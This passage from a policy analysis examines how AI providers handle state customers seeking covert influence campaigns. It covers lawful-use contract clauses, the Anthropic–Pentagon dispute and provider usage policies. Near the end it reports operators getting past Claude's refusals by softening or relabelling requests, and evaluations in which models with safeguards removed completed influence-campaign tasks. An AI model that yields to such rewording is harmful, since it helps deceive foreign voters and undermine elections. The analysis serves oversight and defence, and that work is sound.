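In the United States, the first reviewers are the agency's own lawyers. Simmons told the Senate committee that the CIA may consult the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) on complex, significant or novel questions, or when agencies disagree. Krass said that a covert action needs an OLC opinion only if the finding requires one. Just Security notes that the executive branch treats OLC's advice as binding, and officials who rely on it gain protection from later punishment. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the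 Justice Department’s Golden Shield* describes an executive order that makes the legal views of the president and the attorney general controlling for all officials. A Pentagon lawyer who thinks a campaign breaks the rule on intervention can object but cannot overrule the president or the attorney general.

Congress's intelligence committees can demand the legal basis for a covert action, but the U.S. Code does not require their approval before one starts. The committees can press the president to stop, or Congress can deny the money. How much the committees learn has varied. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that observers of an earlier period described the briefings as oral and often cursory.

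Britain's arrangements are broadly similar. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, inspects the agencies' use of their powers and reports each year. A parliamentary committee also examines the agencies' work, mostly after the event.

An outside company sees very little of this, and will almost never see a finding. It can read the statutes, the general legal positions and the occasional published opinion, which usually appears late and with passages missing. OLC's Venezuela opinion was published with part of its discussion of international law blacked out, and Lawfare reports that the Justice Department has resisted publishing its opinion on military strikes against suspected drug boats.

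The provider can still ask the customer useful questions. If a campaign is covert action, there should be a finding. If the military is running it, someone should be able to name the approving authority. The provider can also ask whether lawyers considered international law or only domestic law. A customer may have good reasons of secrecy for refusing to answer, but then the provider knows only that the government considers its own conduct lawful.

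### Whose law, as of what date, interpreted by whom?

A company reading the words "any lawful purpose" needs to settle three points.

If the clause names only domestic statutes, or doesn't say which law applies, a government will read it to mean domestic law. An American provider could argue that international law is part of American law, but under *The Paquete Habana* that argument is weakest when the president has personally approved the breach of international law. Anyone who wants international law to count should write it into the clause and name custom as well as treaties.

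In a contract, "lawful" can mean lawful when the parties signed or lawful when the government uses the model. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that an OpenAI official said the company meant the law at signing, which the guest authors and an expert they consulted considered an unusual reading. In 2018, a secret military persona campaign in peacetime was open to challenge as covert action without a finding. By the end of 2019, Congress had removed most of that doubt with Section 1631. If "lawful" follows the law as it changes, the customer's rights under a 2018 contract grew without anyone amending it. But a contract fixed to the law of 2021 would leave out the 2022 ban on spending for clandestine operations aimed at Americans. The ban would still bind the Pentagon, but the provider could not point to it as a term of the contract.

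The most important question is often who interprets the law. Tillipman (2026) observes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under an "any lawful use" standard, the government is the first and often the only interpreter at the moment of use, and a contractor's remedies come too late to matter. A clause could instead let the provider pause a use while the parties resolve a disagreement, but a military customer has reason to refuse a term that could interrupt an operation.

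Suppose an American agency asks for text messages that give Belmorans the wrong voting date. If "lawful" means current American law as the agency reads it, the request is probably lawful once the right official approves it. If the clause also covers customary international law, the request is probably unlawful, even if the government is still the interpreter, because the United States has said since 2016 that interfering with another country's ability to hold an election is a prohibited intervention. Including international law would probably not change the answer for the 20,000 personas, because the United States has never publicly accepted a rule against them.

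## What providers' policies and government contracts say

Arland's use of 20,000 personas probably breaks no settled rule of international law, and an American agency could lawfully run a similar campaign with the right approval. The only clear rule against such a campaign may therefore be the model provider's own. Providers publish rules for all their users, but some negotiate different ones with governments.

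### Anthropic's ban on deceptive campaigns

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company already prohibited fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but had spread the restrictions across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic gathered them into one section after finding that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude for such activities. The section covers both political and commercial deception.

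The new section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using fake personas or media outlets to mislead people about where a message comes from, how many people hold a view, or whether they are talking to a human. It also bans hiding who sponsors content meant to influence the public or officials, and spreading such content through websites that only look independent. Users may not build tools for such campaigns and sell them as a service, which the Kenyan marketer did, or plant misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to draw on.

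None of these bans depends on whether a message is false, whether anyone believes it or whether it coerces a state. They would rule out four of the five operations that Arland might run against Belmora, most clearly the personas. Other sections forbid undisclosed synthetic media of a candidate, false information about voting procedures and interference with vote counting. Only the open television broadcasts could comply, provided the scripts contained nothing false or misleading. But on the reading that best fits existing law, only the false dates and the altered count are prohibited interventions.

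The policy requires users to obey the laws "in your jurisdiction", which for a ministry are mainly those of its own state. It does not mention international law. A campaign that is lawful at home would meet the jurisdiction requirement but still break the ban on deception.

The June 2024 version of Anthropic's policy prohibited fake personas that misled people about a message's origin "without consent or legal right", so a government could have argued that its own statutes gave it the right. The current ban has no such qualification and exempts only parody, satire and fiction that the user clearly discloses.

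### The clause for government customers

The November version keeps a clause from the 2024 policy that lets Anthropic agree to different restrictions with some government customers, fitted to each one's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic may do this only if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate to limit the harm.

Every ban is negotiable under the clause, so Anthropic could in principle relax the one on deceptive campaigns, with its own judgement as the real limit. The reference to a customer's mission and legal authorities would not prevent this, because influencing foreign audiences is the mission of a military psychological operations unit, and American law authorizes the Pentagon to do it secretly.

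In 2024 Anthropic said it might use that judgement to let carefully selected government bodies analyse foreign intelligence with Claude, but that its other restrictions would remain, including the ban on disinformation campaigns. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon was broader and also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court gives these activities as examples and does not mention influence campaigns.

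### Other providers

OpenAI, Google and Meta also publish rules that cover at least part of a covert campaign. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version. The three older versions may have changed since.

| Provider and version | Does it ban covert influence? | Is there an exception for states? | Does it mention international law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes, in a separate section on deceptive campaigns | Yes, through tailored contracts | No |
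| OpenAI, October 2025 | Yes, in substance: it bans deceit, impersonation and foreign or domestic election interference | National security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's review and approval | No |
| Google, December 2024 | Partly: it bans impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes when the aim is to deceive | None specific to states, but Google may allow a use whose public benefits substantially outweigh its harms | Not in this policy, though Google's AI principles refer to it |
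| Meta, licence policy for its open Llama 4 models, April 2025 | Yes, in substance: it bans disinformation, false online engagement and passing off output as human | Not in the policy, but Meta has separately allowed American national security agencies to use Llama | No |

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from a site that tracks companies' terms, also summarises an OpenAI rule against building AI personas for covert influence operations. OpenAI has applied its rules to users linked to the Chinese and Russian governments, as in the cases of the data-centre posts and the Rybar tweets.

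Of the policies in the table, Google's principles come closest to an international law standard. Until February 2025, Google promised not to pursue technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The revised version promises human oversight and due diligence to align Google's work with those principles. This is weaker because it describes a process and no longer rules anything out.

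Meta's ban is the hardest to enforce. Anyone can download the Llama models and run them on their own computers, so Meta has no account to close and cannot see the prompts. An intelligence agency that wanted to avoid a provider's supervision would have reason to choose such a model.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024.

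That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause that would make the model available to it and its contractors "for all lawful uses". According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

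Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the surveillance exception by arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company made the exception for lethal autonomous warfare because it considered Claude too unreliable for a use in which a mistake could have grave consequences.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on the 27th to accept the language. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

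Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI says the signed agreement bars using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems or high-stakes automated decisions. Google and xAI soon reached agreements for classified military networks. Hegseth's January order required the lawful-use language in all three agreements.

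Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair procedure. She also found no reasonable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban.

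In the Washington case, by contrast, the federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges worried about the model's unpredictability. Judge Rao, one of the two, called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a doubtful reason for singling out Anthropic, since the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other models of that kind.

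On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority concluded that the Pentagon had enough evidence to doubt whether the military could depend on Claude, given the model's built-in limits and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions is not a supply-chain risk in the legal sense.

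Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different statutes, although the judges disagree about free speech and due process. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the Washington decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat.

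For a provider that wants to forbid covert influence, the September ruling matters more than the surveillance and weapons terms that led to it. If a contractor's restrictions can make its product unreliable, a ban on fake personas is as open to that reasoning as a ban on autonomous weapons. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, has an interest in the outcome, but the uncertainty is real while the full court has yet to act.

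### Why do the two exceptions leave out foreign influence?

Anthropic's first exception protects Americans from surveillance, and its second concerns weapons. Neither mentions persuading people abroad, so they don't cover a secret campaign aimed at Belmora's voters.

One interpretation is that Anthropic was prepared to let the Pentagon use Claude for any influence campaign that American law permits. If a contract allows all lawful uses except two, and influence campaigns are not one of the two, the natural conclusion is that it allows them. Anthropic had also agreed to remove most of its other restrictions, and Amodei said in February that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

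The other interpretation is that the exceptions show only where the negotiations broke down. A company can refuse to give up two limits and still intend to bargain over the rest. Anthropic explained in 2024 that its ban on disinformation campaigns applied even to selected government bodies, and its current policy keeps a general ban. The parties never signed the new contract, so its terms on other subjects were never settled.

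The first interpretation is stronger as a reading of the contract the Pentagon wanted than as an account of Anthropic's intentions. If a lawful-use contract leaves out a restriction, the provider has little to enforce, whatever its general policy for other customers. The evidence about Anthropic's intentions is much weaker because the District Court for the Northern District of California identifies the two restrictions the company kept but does not list the ones it agreed to give up.

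Anthropic could have defended a third exception, covering influence campaigns, with the argument it used for surveillance. That argument is that the law was written before AI made such activity easy. Congress wrote the covert action statute in 1991, when a campaign using 20,000 convincing fake citizens would have needed a large staff. Anthropic's argument about reliability would not have helped, because language models already write fake personas well enough.

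Anthropic might have been unable to enforce even an express ban. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything. The company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, and it can enforce its usage policy only through the contract. In its ordinary products, by contrast, its safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it.

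### What the contract documents show

In September 2026 The Intercept published its account of more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents, many of which the government had heavily redacted, cover the July 2025 agreements with the four companies and some later amendments.

Besides selling software, the companies promised in the agreements to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own models and join exercises that simulated real situations. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Google was also to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI.

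Through this cooperation, a provider could learn things that it would never learn from monitoring accounts. An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February allows the company's engineers to work inside military commands. An engineer who helps a command set up a system that writes posts in the voices of foreign citizens would know what the system was for, but secrecy rules might well prevent that engineer from telling OpenAI's policy staff.

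The Intercept describes applications that include warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence, but not influence campaigns. This is weak evidence that nobody planned any, because the government redacted the descriptions of several later deliverables. It also redacted an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The released documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on their classified agreements.

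In two of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision.

The documents are good evidence that someone proposed the language, but they do not show that OpenAI accepted it. Two parties to a contract agree that it did not, though both have reason to play the matter down, and the redactions prevent outsiders from checking their account.

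A model's refusal may be the last safeguard on a network that the provider cannot watch. ChatGPT's refusal apparently did not stop the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the operator did not get its help with the plan. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A general promise of few refusals would reduce both the refusals that protect against misuse and those that obstruct legitimate work. A limit on covert influence would be much weaker if the customer could have the model trained to ignore it.

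### Who should decide which uses are acceptable?

The case for the government rests first on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold funding, but nobody elected the executives of an AI company. A government may also know facts it cannot share, such as the identity of a terrorist recruiter whom a fake account is meant to mislead.

A second argument is that commanders who build a plan around a model need to know it will work when they carry the plan out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Hegseth likewise told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

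Supporters of letting suppliers set limits on use can answer that a company knows its product best. Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons were about what Claude could do reliably, and a customer should want to hear such doubts before relying on the model. A company may also have moral reasons to refuse to take part in lawful activities, as people and firms often do.

The argument from accountability is also weakest for covert influence. The public cannot judge a campaign that the government keeps secret, and the people it deceives live abroad and cannot vote in American elections. Congress learns something, but often after the campaign has begun. Since American officials may treat a breach of customary international law as a policy drawback rather than a legal bar, a lawful-use clause can leave foreign voters with very little protection.

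Company policy is not a stable protection either. OpenAI explicitly banned military uses until 2024, and Google dropped its own ban on surveillance and weapons work the following year. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that letting AI companies judge life-or-death risks is a "subversion of democratic processes". She would rely on independent assessments of the companies' models. That seems sensible for safety testing, but a secret campaign would be as hard for an outside assessor to detect as for the provider.

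The two sides agree on more than their public quarrel suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. The two sides disagree mainly about what the government may do to a company that refuses, and whether a supplier may keep any say over its model once the military depends on it.

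A limit that both parties agree on in advance avoids much of the problem. If the contract excludes covert campaigns aimed at foreign civilians, a commander knows not to plan one with that model and can use another. An unwritten veto in the middle of an operation is much harder to defend. Written restrictions still have drawbacks, because neither party can foresee every use, and a government with enough willing suppliers can avoid the one that asks for them.

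### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

Microsoft offers a precedent for withdrawing services from a state customer. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing vast numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

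Smith relied on Microsoft's own rule against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians and did not accuse Israel of breaking international law, so the company did not need to settle a legal argument with a government before acting. It limited its response to particular services and continued its other work for Israel, including cyber security.

The case shows how much a provider may depend on outsiders for information. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It took action over surveillance only after journalists described a specific system. Smith said the company had used its own business records and had not read the customer's stored data.

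A provider would learn much less about an influence campaign from similar records. If each of 20,000 personas published five 100-word posts a day, the model would write 10 million words a day. It would write as much for an ordinary ministry if 2,000 officials each requested 5,000 words of summaries and drafts. Recordings of a whole population's phone calls take up a conspicuous amount of storage, but a provider could distinguish the personas' posts from the ministry's documents only by reading the prompts or hearing from someone who had.

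Cutting off the service did not necessarily stop the surveillance. According to The Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. A state that loses access to one language model can switch to another even more easily, and some alternatives are free to download.

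## How a provider can decide whether a state customer's use is hostile

Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 after journalists had described the surveillance system in detail. A model provider will often have to decide earlier, with only a contract, a few prompts and whatever the customer chooses to reveal as evidence. It can still follow the legal steps if it turns them into questions its staff can answer about a particular request.

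The provider needs to know whether the use is hostile, meaning that it is covert or coercive and the target state has not consented to it. This is separate from whether the use breaks international law. Arland's 20,000 personas, for example, are hostile but probably lawful.

### Seven questions about a request

| Question | What the provider can check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer, and for whom does it act? | The contract, the source of the money, the people who receive the output | A contractor will not name its client |
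| Who is the audience? | The languages, places and platforms in the request | "Internal" material written in another country's slang |
| Does the campaign hide its source? | Bylines, account names, instructions about tone | Invented authors, or an order to remove a state outlet's name |
| Could the task obstruct voting, public health or emergency response? | Dates, places, instructions to the public, official names | A message in the name of an election commission or health ministry |
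| Has the target state consented? | A written request from someone who can speak for that state, and its limits | Only a party or an exiled group has agreed |
| Is there an armed conflict? | Who is fighting, and where the audience lives | The campaign reaches a country outside the war |
| Which legal category fits, and how sure is that? | The answers to the other questions | The result depends on a rule that governments dispute |

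To assess the customer, a provider can borrow from guidance that the US State Department published in 2020 for companies selling surveillance products to foreign governments. *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists warning signs such as a buyer who is probably not the only user. Under the guidance, sellers should also ask whether the buyer will pass the work to contractors, and should examine the record of the particular agency as well as the government. A warning sign alone does not mean the seller should abandon the deal. The guidance is voluntary and concerns surveillance, but the same checks would help identify a ministry behind a marketing firm.

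A use of a model hides its source if readers would be wrong about who is speaking or paying. A minister who reads out a speech drafted by a model deceives nobody about whose policy it is. In one of the cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, a contractor wrote openly for Sputnik's Spanish service. The contractor also supplied a Telegram channel, which hid the source by posing as an independent local voice.

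In a hypothetical case, a contractor asks a provider for 3,000 short posts in the voices of Belmoran voters, all criticising Castell, for "message testing". Arland's information ministry is paying. If the ministry shows the posts only to a focus group that knows what they are, it deceives nobody, so the provider should ask where the posts will go. The next day the contractor asks for software to schedule posts from 20,000 accounts, so the posts are very likely meant to pass as the views of real voters. Belmora has not consented, there is no war, and the posts do not obstruct the vote. The operation is therefore hostile but probably breaks no settled rule of international law.

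A provider can estimate how likely it is to be helping with a prohibited intervention by multiplying its confidence about the facts by its confidence about the law. Suppose the posts also give a wrong polling date. If the provider is 80% sure that the contractor will send them to real voters, and 90% sure that sending them would be a prohibited intervention, it can be 72% sure that it would be helping with a prohibited intervention.

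The certainty a provider needs depends on the harm. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 set of standards for companies, measure the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope and whether anyone can put it right. A voter who misses an election cannot vote in it afterwards, so 72% certainty is more than enough to refuse the polling messages, but it would be weak grounds for ending a contract that also covers a ministry's translation work.

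### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | The source is open, or the target state has validly consented, and nothing obstructs a public service | Governments have ordinary reasons to address foreign publics | The work may later change |
| Supply with written limits | Most of the work is legitimate, but the model could also serve a covert campaign | The customer can plan around a limit it knows | The provider may be unable to check compliance |
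| Refuse the task | One request is deceptive or obstructive | The customer's other work continues | The customer learns which wording to avoid |
| Refer upward | Facts are missing, the law is disputed, or the customer claims consent without proof | Sales staff do not decide alone | Delay can become a way of never deciding |
| End the contract | The customer has lied to the provider, repeated a breach or tried to obstruct a vote | The provider stops contributing | It loses its influence over the customer and harms legitimate users |

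The provider should refuse the contractor's request in the example and review the rest of the account. If the posts gave a false polling date, the provider should also suspend access while it investigates. The State Department guidance recommends similar action when a seller receives a credible and significant complaint of misuse.

Written limits work best when they describe conduct. Tillipman shows how much can depend on a single word. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that its Pentagon agreement would bar "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance. Without a definition of surveillance, the parties could disagree about whether finding information on Americans during another task breaks the limit. A ban on "intentionally" deceiving foreign voters would have the same weakness. A provider could instead forbid the customer to publish material under the name of a person or organisation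 that does not exist or has not agreed to it, so that nobody would need to prove what the officials intended.

A company can refer cases to a small group with legal and regional knowledge, set the group a deadline and record its reasons. The United Nations advises companies to seek independent expertise as cases become more complex. That is difficult if the customer is the company's own government and the work is secret, because few outside experts will have the necessary clearance.

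Ending the contract is a weak remedy for a campaign that has already run, and it may be impossible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, American officials would have used government powers to keep it until they had a replacement. Refusing individual tasks may also become harder. The General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, proposed a clause for civilian contracts that would forbid AI systems to refuse work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes planned procurement rules that would give the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use. Under such terms, a provider would have to decide before signing.

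### Three places to draw the line

A provider can refuse uses that the customer's own law forbids, uses that international law forbids as most states read it, or any covert deception of a public. The table applies each of these three standards to six requests, assuming the customer is an American agency with the required approval.

| Request | The customer's own law | International law as most states read it | No covert deception of any public |
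|---|---|---|---|
| Open television attacks on a foreign candidate | Supply | Supply | Supply |
| Invented citizens arguing views that real citizens hold | Supply | Supply | Refuse |
| A fabricated bribery video | Supply | Probably supply | Refuse |
| Text messages with a false polling date | Supply | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fake radio traffic to mislead enemy troops in wartime | Supply | Supply | Supply, because the audience is an army |
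| Accurate news for a censored public from a site that hides its state sponsor | Supply | Supply, though China and Iran would object | Refuse |

If a provider judges a campaign by the customer's own law, in practice it has to accept the customer's word. Government lawyers know that law, which makes the test look clear, but an outside company rarely sees the finding or legal opinion that makes a covert operation lawful. The test also protects foreign publics differently depending on who targets them, and a government that passes no law against covert campaigns gains more freedom to buy them. The test's main error is serious, because the provider would supply false polling dates if the customer's law allowed them, and almost no government defends that in public.

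International law in principle treats every state alike. It clearly covers interference with the vote, such as spreading false voting dates, but it is unclear about lies that don't interfere with the vote, and Canada and Austria would disagree about those. Most states have published no position, so any claim about how most states read the law relies partly on their silence. A provider using international law as its threshold would also supply a campaign that invents 20,000 citizens.

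A provider is more likely to have the facts it needs to apply the rule against covert deception, because it may see that the authors are invented long before anyone could measure the effect on an election. The rule applies equally to allies and rivals unless the provider makes exceptions. Anthropic banned an account that it tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, as well as accounts working for Russia and Iran. If a provider exempts only its own government and that government's allies, the rule bans only other countries' propaganda. Staff can test for this bias by swapping the names of the sending and target states in a request and asking whether they would give the same answer.

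The strict rule also prohibits uses that many people would defend, such as a secretly funded news service for people under censorship. A provider can reduce this problem by letting writers stay anonymous while requiring the service to disclose its sponsor. Disclosure may still endanger readers in some cases, because the police would know which government pays for the site.

A provider should apply the strict rule by default and, if it makes an exception, publish the terms as far as secrecy allows. No exception should permit what most states regard as a breach of international law, and the customer should always comply with its own law as well.

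### Should a company overrule an elected government?

The Pentagon's supporters see a supplier's limits on use as a private veto over public decisions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* also treats the dispute with Anthropic as being about whether a company has the authority to withhold its service from uses that the state has declared lawful. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, accepted in March 2026 that the military has a legitimate worry that built-in restrictions might stop it from doing something necessary. OpenAI's Sam Altman similarly told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

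A provider's refusal overrules a government only if the government has no other way to act. An agency that wants 20,000 personas can use another model, hire writers or download a model and run it itself. The objection that a refusal overrules the government is stronger when the military already depends on one supplier. That is a reason to avoid such dependence, but it does not oblige the supplier to agree to every use in advance.

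Covert election interference also affects a second electorate, because Arland's voters chose the government that wants the personas, but Belmora's voters are trying to choose their own. A provider that agrees may help Arland's government take that decision away from Belmora, which refusing would not do.

Letting companies make this decision also raises a democratic objection. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) praises Anthropic's resistance but argues that important questions about military AI should not depend on the courage of one chief executive. It also warns that a thorough company document can seem to settle matters that the public should still be debating. A provider can answer part of this criticism by publishing its rule, applying it to every customer and having more than one person make the decision, but the rule still won't have the authority of a law.

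The Internet Governance Project points out that a competitor can undercut any firm that refuses. It wants laws that protect firms from retaliation for maintaining safety standards. Without such laws, a competitor often gets the contract when a firm refuses.

### What if the law is disputed?

A contract clause that limits use to "lawful" purposes helps least in the cases that cause the most disagreement. A provider doesn't need the clause to know that altering a vote count is wrong. If the use is a fabricated scandal, the customer can cite the governments that require coercion, the provider can cite Costa Rica, and each can claim in good faith that the contract supports its reading. In practice, the customer's reading will prevail when the model is used.

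Adding more legal references to a contract clause does not settle what it prohibits if the parties dispute the rules it cites. They can still agree on conduct without agreeing on the law. A ministry that believes fabricating scandals is lawful can promise not to use a particular company's model for it, just as it might accept a limit on the number of users, without giving up its legal position.

Some governments will reject any limit that goes further than the law, as the Pentagon did. The provider then has to decide whether it would accept the most permissive reading the customer could reasonably adopt. If it would not, it should refuse the contract, since it will have no better chance to object later.

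### What the provider cannot see

This assumes the provider knows what the customer is doing. It may not know this on a classified network, as with the Pentagon's use of Claude. OpenAI says its arrangement with the Pentagon runs only in the cloud, with its classifiers and security-cleared staff in place. Such a system could block a persona campaign as it happens, which a contract cannot do. Tillipman asks whether the system or the contract would prevail if the system blocked a use that the lawful-use clause allowed. The published terms do not answer this question.

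A state may use a model through a contractor. Claude, for example, reached classified networks partly through software sold by Palantir, a data-analysis company. In such arrangements, the relevant terms may be in the developer's agreement with the contractor, and the government may never have signed the developer's restrictions. The State Department's surveillance guidance suggests requiring resellers to make their own checks and to include the limits in every user's licence. It also favours cloud access over installation on the customer's computers, so that the seller can cut off a user who breaks the terms.

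The hardest problem is that each task in a campaign can look innocent. A contractor might ask for a summary of Belmoran opinion polls on Monday, 500 fictional biographies on Tuesday, scheduling software on Wednesday and a more casual version of some political arguments on Thursday. Pollsters, novelists and marketing firms routinely make similar requests.

Operators already disguise their work. The platform aimed at Malaysian voters presented itself as a tool against disinformation, and when Claude refused some requests, the operator negotiated milder wording. In the Central African Republic operation, Claude objected to the political weighting in a scheme for scoring journalists, so the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring. The man behind the fake news in Bangladesh had Claude write image prompts and probably used another company's model to make the images, so neither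 company would have seen the whole operation.

Reviewing an account's activity over months helps because campaigns are repetitive. Anthropic found operators reusing the same doctrine files across hundreds of sessions. Tips from outsiders also help. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from the investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. A provider that serves governments should therefore give journalists, researchers and its own engineers a safe way to report misuse.

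Where nobody is monitoring, the model's refusals matter more. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step methods of influence operators. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94%. If an operator had a 6% chance of success on each attempt, matching Opus 4.7's failure rate, ten independent attempts would give a 46% chance of at least one success.

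In a separate evaluation, Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the newest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. A government that obtained a version with fewer refusals would have much of that ability.

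### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is rare, even an accurate automated detector can flag more legitimate conversations than harmful ones. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 2 in every 100,000 American conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app.

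Suppose 200 of 10 million conversations are violations, and a detector catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It would flag 198 violations and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so about 2% of its flags would be correct.

The detector in this example is probably better than most real ones. For half its alarms to be correct, the provider would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations to about 1 in 50,000.

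The 0.002% is a rough figure, since it amounts to about five conversations in a sample of 250,000. If the true rate were half that, 1 alarm in 100 would be correct, and if it were double, 4 in 100 would be. The figure covers every kind of election violation by ordinary users and does not measure how often governments run influence campaigns.

Election seasons make the problem of false alarms worse. In the October sample, 0.51% of American conversations were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day and that misuse remained rare. If most false alarms come from harmless questions about elections, ten times as many such questions would produce roughly ten times as many false alarms.

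A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another detector with the same accuracy examined the 10,200 flagged conversations, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 196 violations and 10 harmless conversations would remain, so 95% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because both detectors may flag a novelist writing about a stolen election. A human reviewer who can see the account's history is more likely to tell fiction from a violation.

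Knowing who the customer is also helps a provider judge how far to trust a flag. If 1 in every 100 requests from a military psychological operations unit broke the rules, about 91% of the original detector's flags would be correct. So it makes sense to identify customers before searching their prompts, and to examine a few high-risk accounts closely rather than scan every account in the same way. A government customer will reasonably complain that this singles it out. The provider can reply that it looks more closely at any customer with the means and motive to run influence campaigns, regardless of country.

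An alarm should therefore start an inquiry and never by itself cause a refusal or a ban.

### The provider's own exposure

The ban on intervention binds states, so a company that writes false polling dates for Arland does not itself breach it. If the company acts on the ministry's instructions, the law attributes its conduct to Arland. Belmora could still prosecute the company's staff under its own election law if it could reach them.

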